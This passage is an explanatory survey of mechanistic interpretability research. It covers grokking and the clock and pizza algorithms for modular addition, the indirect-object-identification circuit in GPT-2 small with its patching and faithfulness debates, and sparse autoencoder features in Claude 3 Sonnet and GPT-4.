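Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows how the random starting weights determine which frequencies a simpler two-layer network ends up using.

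### What happened before the sudden improvement

Nanda and colleagues then used their explanation to study how the network had changed during training. They calculated the loss with only the five key frequencies left in the scores, and the loss on the training questions with those frequencies removed. Removing them should raise the loss only a little if the network has just memorised the answers, but a lot if it adds by rotation.

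For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the key frequencies did more and more damage because the network was gradually switching to rotation, but its performance on unseen questions hardly changed. That performance improved suddenly between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorised answers faded. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights, since rotation needs smaller weights than memorising does. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar pressure.

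This is good evidence that an explanation of the weights can reveal a change that tests of behaviour miss. But the researchers knew which frequencies to look for only after they had trained the network and analysed it, and they could not predict when the improvement would come. A later theory, recounted by Barez and colleagues, describes grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. Its successful predictions included "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on too little data.

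*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) traces the method to an even earlier stage of training, in networks without attention. Some of these networks were trained on so many wrong answers that they never generalised. The study extracted the phase of each neuron's wave (where its peaks fall) and used the phases to build idealised networks. These reached 95.8 percent accuracy, while the trained networks they were based on scored 0.40 percent. The researchers supplied the clean waves, but the idealised networks would have failed if the phases had been wrong.

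It is less clear why training finds waves at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not discover waves just because a network can add with them, and that earlier theories assumed the waves from the start.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks learned the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, and varied how much the attention heads could respond to the input. Networks with ordinary attention added angles, as Nanda's did, a method the paper calls the clock. Networks whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight usually used another method, called the pizza.

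Both methods place the numbers on circles. The pizza method then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the midpoint's direction from the centre determines the sum. The method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre itself, whatever their sum. On a clock face, this happens with 1 and 7, which sum to 8, and with 2 and 8, which sum to 10.

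The pizza score is therefore the clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are.

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

With 113 numbers and k = 1, 60 + 70 and 93 + 37 both leave a remainder of 17. The clock method gives 17 a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza method gives it 0.96 in the first case but only 0.014 in the second, because 93 and 37 are almost opposite each other on the circle. The network compensates by using several circles. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8 percent accuracy and three gave 91.4 percent.

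When the team kept only one circle in that network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its scores, while the clock formula explained about 75 percent. Someone who had never thought of the pizza method might have accepted 75 percent as a fair fit and attributed the rest to noise.

The two methods do not cover every network either. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers in these experiments, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers, met the team's strict test for circles. The rest also learned to add, some by placing the numbers on lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left those methods for later study.

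### The step that nobody had explained

The account of the circular networks also had a gap. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that earlier researchers had described what enters and leaves the layer of neurons but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Zhong's team had checked that step only by trying all the inputs.

Yip's team found that the neurons in pizza networks approximate the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles and adding up their areas. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the total is the cosine the network needs. The team confirmed this in another 150 transformers. Nanda's paper had described the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, but explaining the neurons to this extent took almost two more years, and the explanation covers only the pizza method.

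*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every set. In the example above, k = 1 favours numbers close to 17, and k = 50 favours a scattered set that includes 26 and 69. The paper compares this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Its theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number it divides by, and the paper reports this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention.

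Whether there is one algorithm or two therefore depends partly on how much detail the description includes. The general account explains why all these networks use a few frequencies, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

The waves also appear beyond the original transformer. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that receives the numbers as pictures. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks with several different learning rules and scored them on one of Zhong's measures. A clock network had scored 0.85 on this measure and a pizza network 0.17. The new networks all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, so none showed the pizza pattern.

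### Two explanations of the same network

Researchers disagreed more sharply about a harder task, in which the network has to work out the result of doing one reordering of five objects and then another. The 120 possible reorderings form a group, roughly a set of operations that can be combined and undone, and so do the numbers in modular addition.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network turns each reordering into a matrix, a grid of numbers that describes a rotation or reflection, then multiplies the matrices and compares the product with each possible answer. Nanda's method for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices describe rotations of a circle. Two families of matrices explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the network's scores, and keeping only that part of the scores reduced the loss by 70 percent.

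In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used exactly the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort the reorderings into classes called cosets, such as all those moving the first object to fifth place. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any reordering. Apart from one trivial case, the team found no evidence of matrix multiplication, and most of the evidence for the matrix theory fitted cosets equally well. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the loss fell, which the coset theory predicts and the matrix theory does not. They wrote that even in such a simple setting, it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

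Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had seen part of the same structure. The structure is easiest to picture with four objects at the corners of a tetrahedron. Every reordering of the objects rotates or reflects the tetrahedron onto itself, a movement that a matrix can describe. All the reorderings that send a given corner to the same place form a coset. The neurons measure where the corners are along a line, so they show signs of both matrices and cosets.

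Wu's team also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that they knew the coset theory could not describe, and got similar results. Interventions can refute an explanation, but one that survives them may still be wrong, especially if nobody has tested it against a good alternative.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed a stricter test. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same thing with much less computation. A program uses the explanation to calculate a minimum accuracy that is guaranteed even if the explanation is wrong, though a poor explanation can make the guarantee weaker or the calculation longer.

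Gross's team tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The table compares three proofs, with guarantees averaged over all the networks.

| How the proof works | Operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
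| Treats the network's main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third loses much more because the explanation leaves out many small, irregular parts of the weights. These parts do little harm in practice, but without a way to predict their combined effect, the proof has to allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues see this as a central obstacle, since the worst case gets rapidly worse as a network gains more parts.

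Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare the explanations of the reordering networks. Proofs based on the coset theory could not guarantee an accuracy above 0 percent for any of the 100 networks they trained. Proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks and took about a third as long as trying every input. For most of the others, these proofs guaranteed nothing. The team inspected those networks after the proofs failed and found that many lacked part of the structure they had described, which they had not noticed before. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

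A true explanation can still yield a weak guarantee, because researchers have to turn it into a proof by hand and may make overly cautious assumptions. A strong guarantee is much harder to get by luck. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also credits the method with measuring accuracy and simplicity together, since an explanation as long as the network would save no work.

### How much the mathematics helped

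Nanda's network learned to use trigonometry without being programmed to, and researchers found the trigonometry in the weights and showed that the network depends on it. Later work on the same small task supports the effort hypothesis, because each team explained something the previous one had missed. But the work was slow. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual analysis for a single layer, and researchers were still publishing new findings about modular addition in 2026.

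Chughtai and colleagues tested the universality claim made by Olah's team. They distinguished a strong form, in which similar training always produces the same circuits, from a weak form, in which only the general principles recur. Their results supported the weak form, as do the changing frequencies in modular addition. Researchers can therefore use an explanation of one network to guide their study of the next, but they still have to examine each network to find its particular circuits.

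These researchers also had unusual advantages. Fourier analysis is the natural way to study remainders, and mathematicians had already worked out the theory of groups. As with XOR, Stander and colleagues could try every possible input, the network was small, and each question had one right answer. They still found the project hard, and they expect real models to be harder.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful. They argue that the main obstacle to a theory of how networks learn is complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can measure everything that happens in training. They value simple cases that can be solved mathematically, as physicists value the hydrogen atom. But they expect the theory that fits realistic networks to fail for many small or handcrafted ones. If they are right, some of what holds for a network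 that does modular addition may not hold for a large language model.

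## GPT-2 small: the circuit that picks the right name

GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 117 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and it learned from ordinary text instead of sums. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research traced how the model produces that name. They called the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

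The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's on average, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The right name scored higher in 99.3 percent of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model. The two figures may measure different things, since Wang's team compared only the two names.

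### How the model settles on Mary

An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current word's query with each earlier word's key. The better the match, the more of that earlier word's value it copies. One head can therefore influence which words a later head copies from by changing the later head's query.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and the circuit uses 26 of them. Together they carry out a method a person could follow: find the names, cross out any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

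1. **Detecting the repeat.** At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Other heads get the same information by a longer route. *Previous token heads* copy "John" into the position of the word after it, "went", and *induction heads* at the second "John" find that copy. These three groups contain nine heads.
2. **Suppressing John.** At the last word, "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pass on what the earlier heads recorded there. They change the queries of the next group so that it avoids both the word "John" and the place where "John" first appeared. The signal about the place has the larger effect.
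3. **Copying Mary.** Three *name mover heads*, also at "to", attend to the names in the sentence and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Since the earlier heads have steered them away from John, that is mostly Mary.

Two *negative name mover heads* instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang's team speculates that they hedge the prediction, because training heavily penalises confident mistakes. The remaining eight heads are backups.

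### Activation patching and path patching

Researchers find such heads by activation patching, which requires three runs of the model. They run the original sentence and store its activations, then do the same with an altered sentence in which no name repeats, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Then they run the original again, but replace one component's activation with the one stored from the altered sentence. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, that component carried information the answer depends on. Researchers can also put an original activation into the altered run to test whether that component is enough to restore the answer.

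A change to one head affects everything after it, so activation patching does not show which later component used the information. Path patching, which Wang's team introduced, isolates a single route. To test whether head A influences head B directly, the researchers change A's output only as B receives it. The change can reach B through layers of neurons but not through other attention heads. The researchers then recompute everything after B normally and measure Mary's lead.

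The team worked backwards from the output. Path patching to the logits revealed the name movers. Patching the routes into the name movers' queries revealed the S-inhibition heads, and patching the routes into those heads' values revealed the heads that detect the repeat. The researchers also checked what the name movers do by passing names through their weights. The same name was among the top five outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

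### The backup heads

To check that they had found every name mover, the researchers ablated all three at once. Mary's lead fell by only 5 percent because eight other heads took over the copying, though only four of them had closely resembled name movers beforehand. Wang's team suspects the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup components.

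This complicates the ablation test that worked well on the XOR network, where nothing could make up for a missing neuron. In GPT-2 small, ablating a component can have little effect even if the model normally relies on it.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang's team tested the circuit by ablating every head outside it, replacing each head's activation with its average over altered sentences from the same template. The average keeps information about where a name belongs but not about which name appears twice.

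| Test | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the circuit alone do as well as the whole model? | It kept 87% of the right name's lead |
| Completeness | If the same heads are removed from the circuit and the model, do the two still match? | Closely for random sets and whole groups, but a targeted search found gaps of up to 87% of the original lead |
| Minimality | Does each part of the circuit matter once certain others are gone? | Yes, by at least 1% of the original lead |

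The two 87 percent figures match by coincidence. The failure on completeness is the more serious result, because it means the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The team also could not look for every such failure, because twenty-six heads allow 67 million combinations. Theorists have since proved that many searches of this kind are computationally hard.

The faithfulness score is also weaker evidence than it looks. A simpler circuit that omits the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. So a circuit can score higher by leaving out heads that the model uses.

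The account also omits the layers of neurons, which the team left running throughout. Ablating any one of these layers except the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones at once destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The 87 percent figure therefore applies to how attention heads route names while the neuron layers are running.

A good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating both names should make errors more common. Wang's team tested this with passages in which John and Mary go to the store, an extra sentence mentions that Mary had a good day, and John then hands someone a bottle of milk. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent, so the added length did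 not cause the increase. The prediction succeeded, though the researchers admit that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the team's account did not cover.

### A score that depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the circuit's faithfulness score ranges from below 0 percent to above 100 percent depending on the method of ablation. A negative score means that the ablated model ranks John above Mary. A score above 100 percent means that it gives Mary a larger lead over John than the whole model does.

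Wang's team described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the word positions Wang's team specified, the median score was well above 100 percent. They find this worrying because this version of the test is closest to what Wang's team claimed. Scores fell when they took replacement activations from a single altered sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every word position.

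The circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the whole model gives Mary a lead of 4 in one sentence and 1 in another, and the circuit gives her a lead of 2 in both. Averaging the leads first gives the circuit a score of 80 percent, because its average of 2 is 80 percent of the whole model's 2.5. Scoring each sentence first gives 50 and 200 percent, which average 125 percent.

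Scores for single sentences vary widely, and a few reach tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that these extremes are largely harmless and come from how the score is defined. If Mary leads by 0.01 in the full model and by 2 in the circuit, the circuit scores 20,000 percent. This explains the most extreme scores, but not why the average changes with the ablation method.

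Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero also erases the information that a name should come next, so a circuit tested this way must include the parts that supply it. Replacing activations with their averages preserves this information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Neither test is wrong, but a faithfulness score means little unless the researchers say which one they used.

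*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied three strict statistical tests to six published circuits. The first requires that, on a random sentence, the circuit be as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse. The second requires that the rest of the model, with the circuit removed, do no better on sentences the full model handles well than on other sentences. The third requires that the circuit have no superfluous connections. Two circuits that researchers had compiled into tiny transformers passed all three tests. The name circuit failed all three, and Shi's team could remove about 20 percent of its connections with little effect.

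But the name circuit was more faithful than random circuits with 90 percent of the model's connections. Wang's team had found something real, though its boundaries are uncertain.

### Automating the search

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the long series of patching experiments with a program called ACDC. It starts with the whole network and works back from the output. It patches one connection at a time with an activation from an altered input and measures how far the model's predictions shift. If the shift is below a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection.

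One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. On the name task, the circuit it recovered contained only heads from Wang's circuit. But it tends to miss the negative name movers, and its results depend heavily on the threshold and the choice of score. A person still has to work out what each part ACDC keeps does.

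Some of ACDC's apparent errors came from the reference circuits used to score it. Miller and colleagues re-examined two tiny transformers whose algorithms were known in advance. The reference circuits were based on ablation that sets activations to zero, while the search methods replaced activations with those from other inputs. When the ablations matched, ACDC and two rival methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

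The name circuit is now famous, so an AI agent doing interpretability research that seems to rediscover it may just be repeating published descriptions of it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

### Whether a second search finds the same circuit

Newer methods estimate the importance of every connection from a few runs of the model, so researchers can easily repeat a search. The results often disagree. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) compared variants of one method on the name task in a Llama model. For two of the circuits, only 7.1 percent of the connections that appeared in at least one appeared in both.

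Better methods can reduce this instability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeated its procedure 40 times on image networks, and the overlap between runs exceeded 0.95 even for the least stable image categories. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but it could still be making the same mistake in every run.

Wording is a harder problem. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different sentence templates, both on the name task and on two others. In one of those, subject-verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can list every way of phrasing the task. Their argument supports the limits hypothesis for whole tasks, but researchers might still explain one answer at a time, as later work with attribution graphs tries to do.

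Two circuits that look different may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with one set of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. The researchers also trained small transformers on a task requiring two separate mechanisms, and their tests correctly distinguished them.

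Makou and colleagues changed the words but not the templates, so their result does not refute the finding about templates. But it weakens any direct inference from different circuits to different mechanisms. They also cite earlier work that found consistent name circuits across models of several sizes, which supports the universality claim that Olah's team made about image networks.

### From GPT-2 small to Chinchilla

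In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same methods work on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how Chinchilla gets from the text of the right answer to its letter (A, B, C or D) in multiple-choice questions, but did not try to explain how it determines which answer is right. A version with 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 26 percent of the time, about the rate of guessing, while the full model did so 68 percent of the time.

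The methods for locating components transferred well to Chinchilla. The model has 5,120 attention heads, but 32 heads and 13 layers of neurons accounted for 80 percent of the direct push towards the right letter. Patching these 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance on the six subjects the team chose. Some of the heads are "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right option's letter and copy it, much as name movers copy Mary. Other heads supply them with information from the text of the right answer.

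The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects overall, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this.

The researchers had more trouble working out what information the correct letter heads use. For ordinary questions, they could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions each without harming performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item", and altered the questions to test this. Changing the punctuation between options or deleting the introduction made little difference. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore seem to use both a general feature for place in a list and something specific to the usual letters. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself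 did the task badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The team also tried to write what these heads do as a short computer program, with variables for each item's number and the correct item's number. They found that the variable names were only roughly accurate, because the heads' responses change with the labels. The program is easy to read, but readers can't use it to predict what the heads would do with options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

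## Claude 3 Sonnet: extracting features with a second network

Wang's team did not explain GPT-2 small's layers of neurons. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, and researchers at Anthropic thought superposition was the cause. Between 2022 and 2024 they worked out how superposition could arise, built a tool called the sparse autoencoder to separate the superposed features, and applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Sparse autoencoders dominated mechanistic interpretability for about a year, until many researchers moved on because of a series of poor results.

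### Three features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress a long list of numbers into a shorter one and then recover the original. Each number in the long list, x, stands for a feature. It is usually zero and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network uses a grid of weights, W, to turn x into the shorter list, h, then uses the same weights in reverse to estimate x.

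h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is a direction, the list of numbers that a feature adds to h when it is present. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′. Storing one more feature lowers the error whenever that feature appears. But if its direction is not perpendicular to the others, it also changes the readings of other features, which is called interference. Storing more features than h has dimensions can reduce the overall error only if the network uses ReLU and the features are rare.

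Three equally common features fit best into two dimensions as an equilateral triangle.

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network reads each feature by multiplying h by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products. The table shows what happens when b is zero.

| Features present | h | Readings of A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
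| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature appears alone, the interference is negative and ReLU removes all of it. When two features appear together, each comes out at half strength, and when all three appear, they cancel out.

If each feature is fully present with probability p, independently of the others, the triangle's average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The network could instead store two features perfectly and always output the average value of the third, with an error of p(1 − p). The triangle's error is lower when p is below one third, and about 65 times lower at p = 0.01.

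Larger spaces can fit far more directions with little overlap. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. But the overlaps from 100 active features would add up to about 0.3, so the scheme still works only if most features are absent most of the time.

In larger toy networks, the features arranged themselves into pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, and jumped from one arrangement to another as the features became rarer. Elhage and colleagues thought some of this might be "too elegant to be true" outside the toy model, and said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. They had chosen the features themselves, so they could check how the network stored each one, but nobody has a list of features for a language model. The toy model shows that training can produce superposition, though Cammarata's 2026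 essay disputes that InceptionV1 uses it at all.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations, x, from one place in a language model and rewrites it in two steps.

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The first step, the encoder, computes how active each feature is. The second, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activity. The directions d₁, d₂ and so on have length 1 and together make up the autoencoder's dictionary. Training adjusts both the encoder and the decoder to reduce a loss with two parts.

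loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part of the loss measures how much the copy differs from the original. The second is a penalty on using features, weighted by λ. With a larger λ, the autoencoder uses fewer features but makes a less accurate copy. Researchers don't specify in advance which features it should learn.

The triangle shows why the penalty helps. Suppose feature B is present alone, so the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with the triangle's three directions rebuilds these activations using B at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary with the directions left, right, up and down rebuilds them equally well, but it needs 0.5 of left and 0.87 of up, for a penalty of 1.37λ, so over many examples training favours the triangle's directions.

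The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how active a feature is. In this example, the loss is lowest at a strength of 1 − λ/2 instead of the true value of 1. The loss also does not determine how finely to divide concepts. Splitting a bridge feature into two with the same direction, one for English text and one for Japanese, changes neither the error nor the total penalty. But if the model's activations differ slightly between the two languages, splitting the feature makes the copy more accurate. A bigger dictionary therefore tends to have narrower features, a pattern known as feature splitting.

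### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, started with a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The team had first tried to prevent such mixtures by training networks in which very few neurons could fire at once. This removed superposition but not polysemantic neurons. For example, a network might have a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations to handle, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 0.82. If it fires in two, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, so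 designing superposition out of a network may not make its neurons readable.

The team trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and the team studied one with 4,096 features most closely. It included features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and Hebrew. A person who rated features and neurons without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret. In another test, the team gave a language model a description of a feature or neuron and had it predict which words that feature or neuron would make more likely. The model was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

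Feature splitting sometimes revealed distinctions that the researchers had not thought to look for. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a code that turns computer files into strings of letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One fired mostly on letters and one mostly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it fired on those that contained ordinary text.

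Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy damaged the model's predictions 21 percent as much as switching the layer off. The team therefore credits the features with 79 percent of the layer's contribution, or 94.5 percent for the largest dictionary. These figures measure the quality of the copy, not of people's descriptions of the features. In a stricter test, a language model would predict every feature's activation from its description, and the network would run on those predictions. The team estimated that doing this with 100,000 features for one passage of about 4,000 word pieces would have cost at least $12,500.

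When Anthropic announced the work, it described the next main obstacle to interpreting large models as one of engineering rather than science.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for which they trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each piece of text, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations.

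The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It fired strongly on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum while Claude answered questions, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version.

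Another feature fired on code that misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It fired on this mistake in three programming languages but did not fire on it in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and other faults in code. When the researchers forced the feature's activation up, Claude invented an error message for working code. Forcing it down made Claude respond to faulty code with the output a correct version would have produced.

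Such large changes show what a feature can do, but ordinary text never produces them. Setting a feature to zero where it is naturally active is a better test of its normal role. The team did this with a passage that says John wants to be alone and stops after "John feels". One feature for wanting to be alone and one for sadness did the most to make "sad" a more likely next word than "happy".

The names of features can be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the paper, objects that most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Anthropic's researchers had found that the feature activated weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. They argued that strong activations matter most because they affect the model most. That is reasonable for steering, but someone who uses the feature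 for detection would have to choose an activation threshold. The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 had the same problem at low activations.

The dictionary was also far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. A concept that appears once in a billion word pieces would need a dictionary of roughly a billion working features. In the largest dictionary, 65 percent of the features were "dead", meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million word pieces. That leaves about 12 million working features, so Amodei's later figure of over 30 million features in a medium-sized model appears to include the dead ones.

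Templeton and colleagues thought the full set of features was probably orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found. Finding all the features in every layer with their methods would take more computing power than it took to train Claude.

### GPT-4 and the unexplained remainder

In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues published a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They dropped the penalty and kept a fixed number of the most active features each time, which stops the autoencoder from underestimating how active those features are. With this and other changes, only 7 percent of the features were dead.

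When the team replaced the activations at just one point in GPT-4 with the autoencoder's copy, the model kept 98.2 percent of its performance, measured against switching off the residual stream. Switching it off ruins a model so thoroughly that even a poor copy scores well. The team also used a better measure of the loss, the computing power needed to train an equally good model, and found that GPT-4 with the copy in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its computing power.

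A bigger dictionary may not recover everything the copy loses. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the copy's error in terms of n, the number of features in the dictionary, and k, the number active at once.

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on the dictionary's size. With 32 active features and a dictionary of 16 million, the formula gives an error of about 30 percent of the variation in the activations. Even an infinitely large dictionary would leave an error of about 20 percent.

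The formula describes this kind of autoencoder, so the 20 percent does not measure how much of GPT-4 is inexplicable. Gao's team suggests that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise. A feature that needs several dimensions, such as the circles in modular addition, would be awkward to express as a few separate directions, but a different tool could explain it. Noise that the model does not use would need no explanation, but the loss in GPT-4's performance suggests that at least some of the remainder is useful.

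### Different runs, random networks and a dead salmon

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a Llama 3 model with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Each dictionary had 131,000 features, and only about 30 percent of them appeared in both. If the network had one true list of features, the two autoencoders should have found roughly the same ones.

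This is partly because the loss permits many equally good ways to divide up concepts. Feature splitting also means that two runs could find the same general concept but split it differently. It may also mean that networks have no single correct list of parts, which Williams and colleagues would not count as a failure. But it undermines any attempt to count a model's features, or to infer from a missing feature that the model lacks the concept.

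Readable features can also come from an untrained network. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and the features scored about as high on automatic tests of interpretability as those from trained models. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling their network's weights. They found many features that fired on a single word, such as "file" or "nature", but could make little sense of the others.

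The two results are compatible. Text has patterns of its own, and even random weights pass some of them on, so a feature for one word is easy to describe and earns a high score. The scoring is seriously flawed because it does not separate what the network has learned from what was already in the text. The flaw is much less damaging to features such as the one for errors in code, which consistently affects what Claude writes next, since a random network has no writing ability for a feature to affect.

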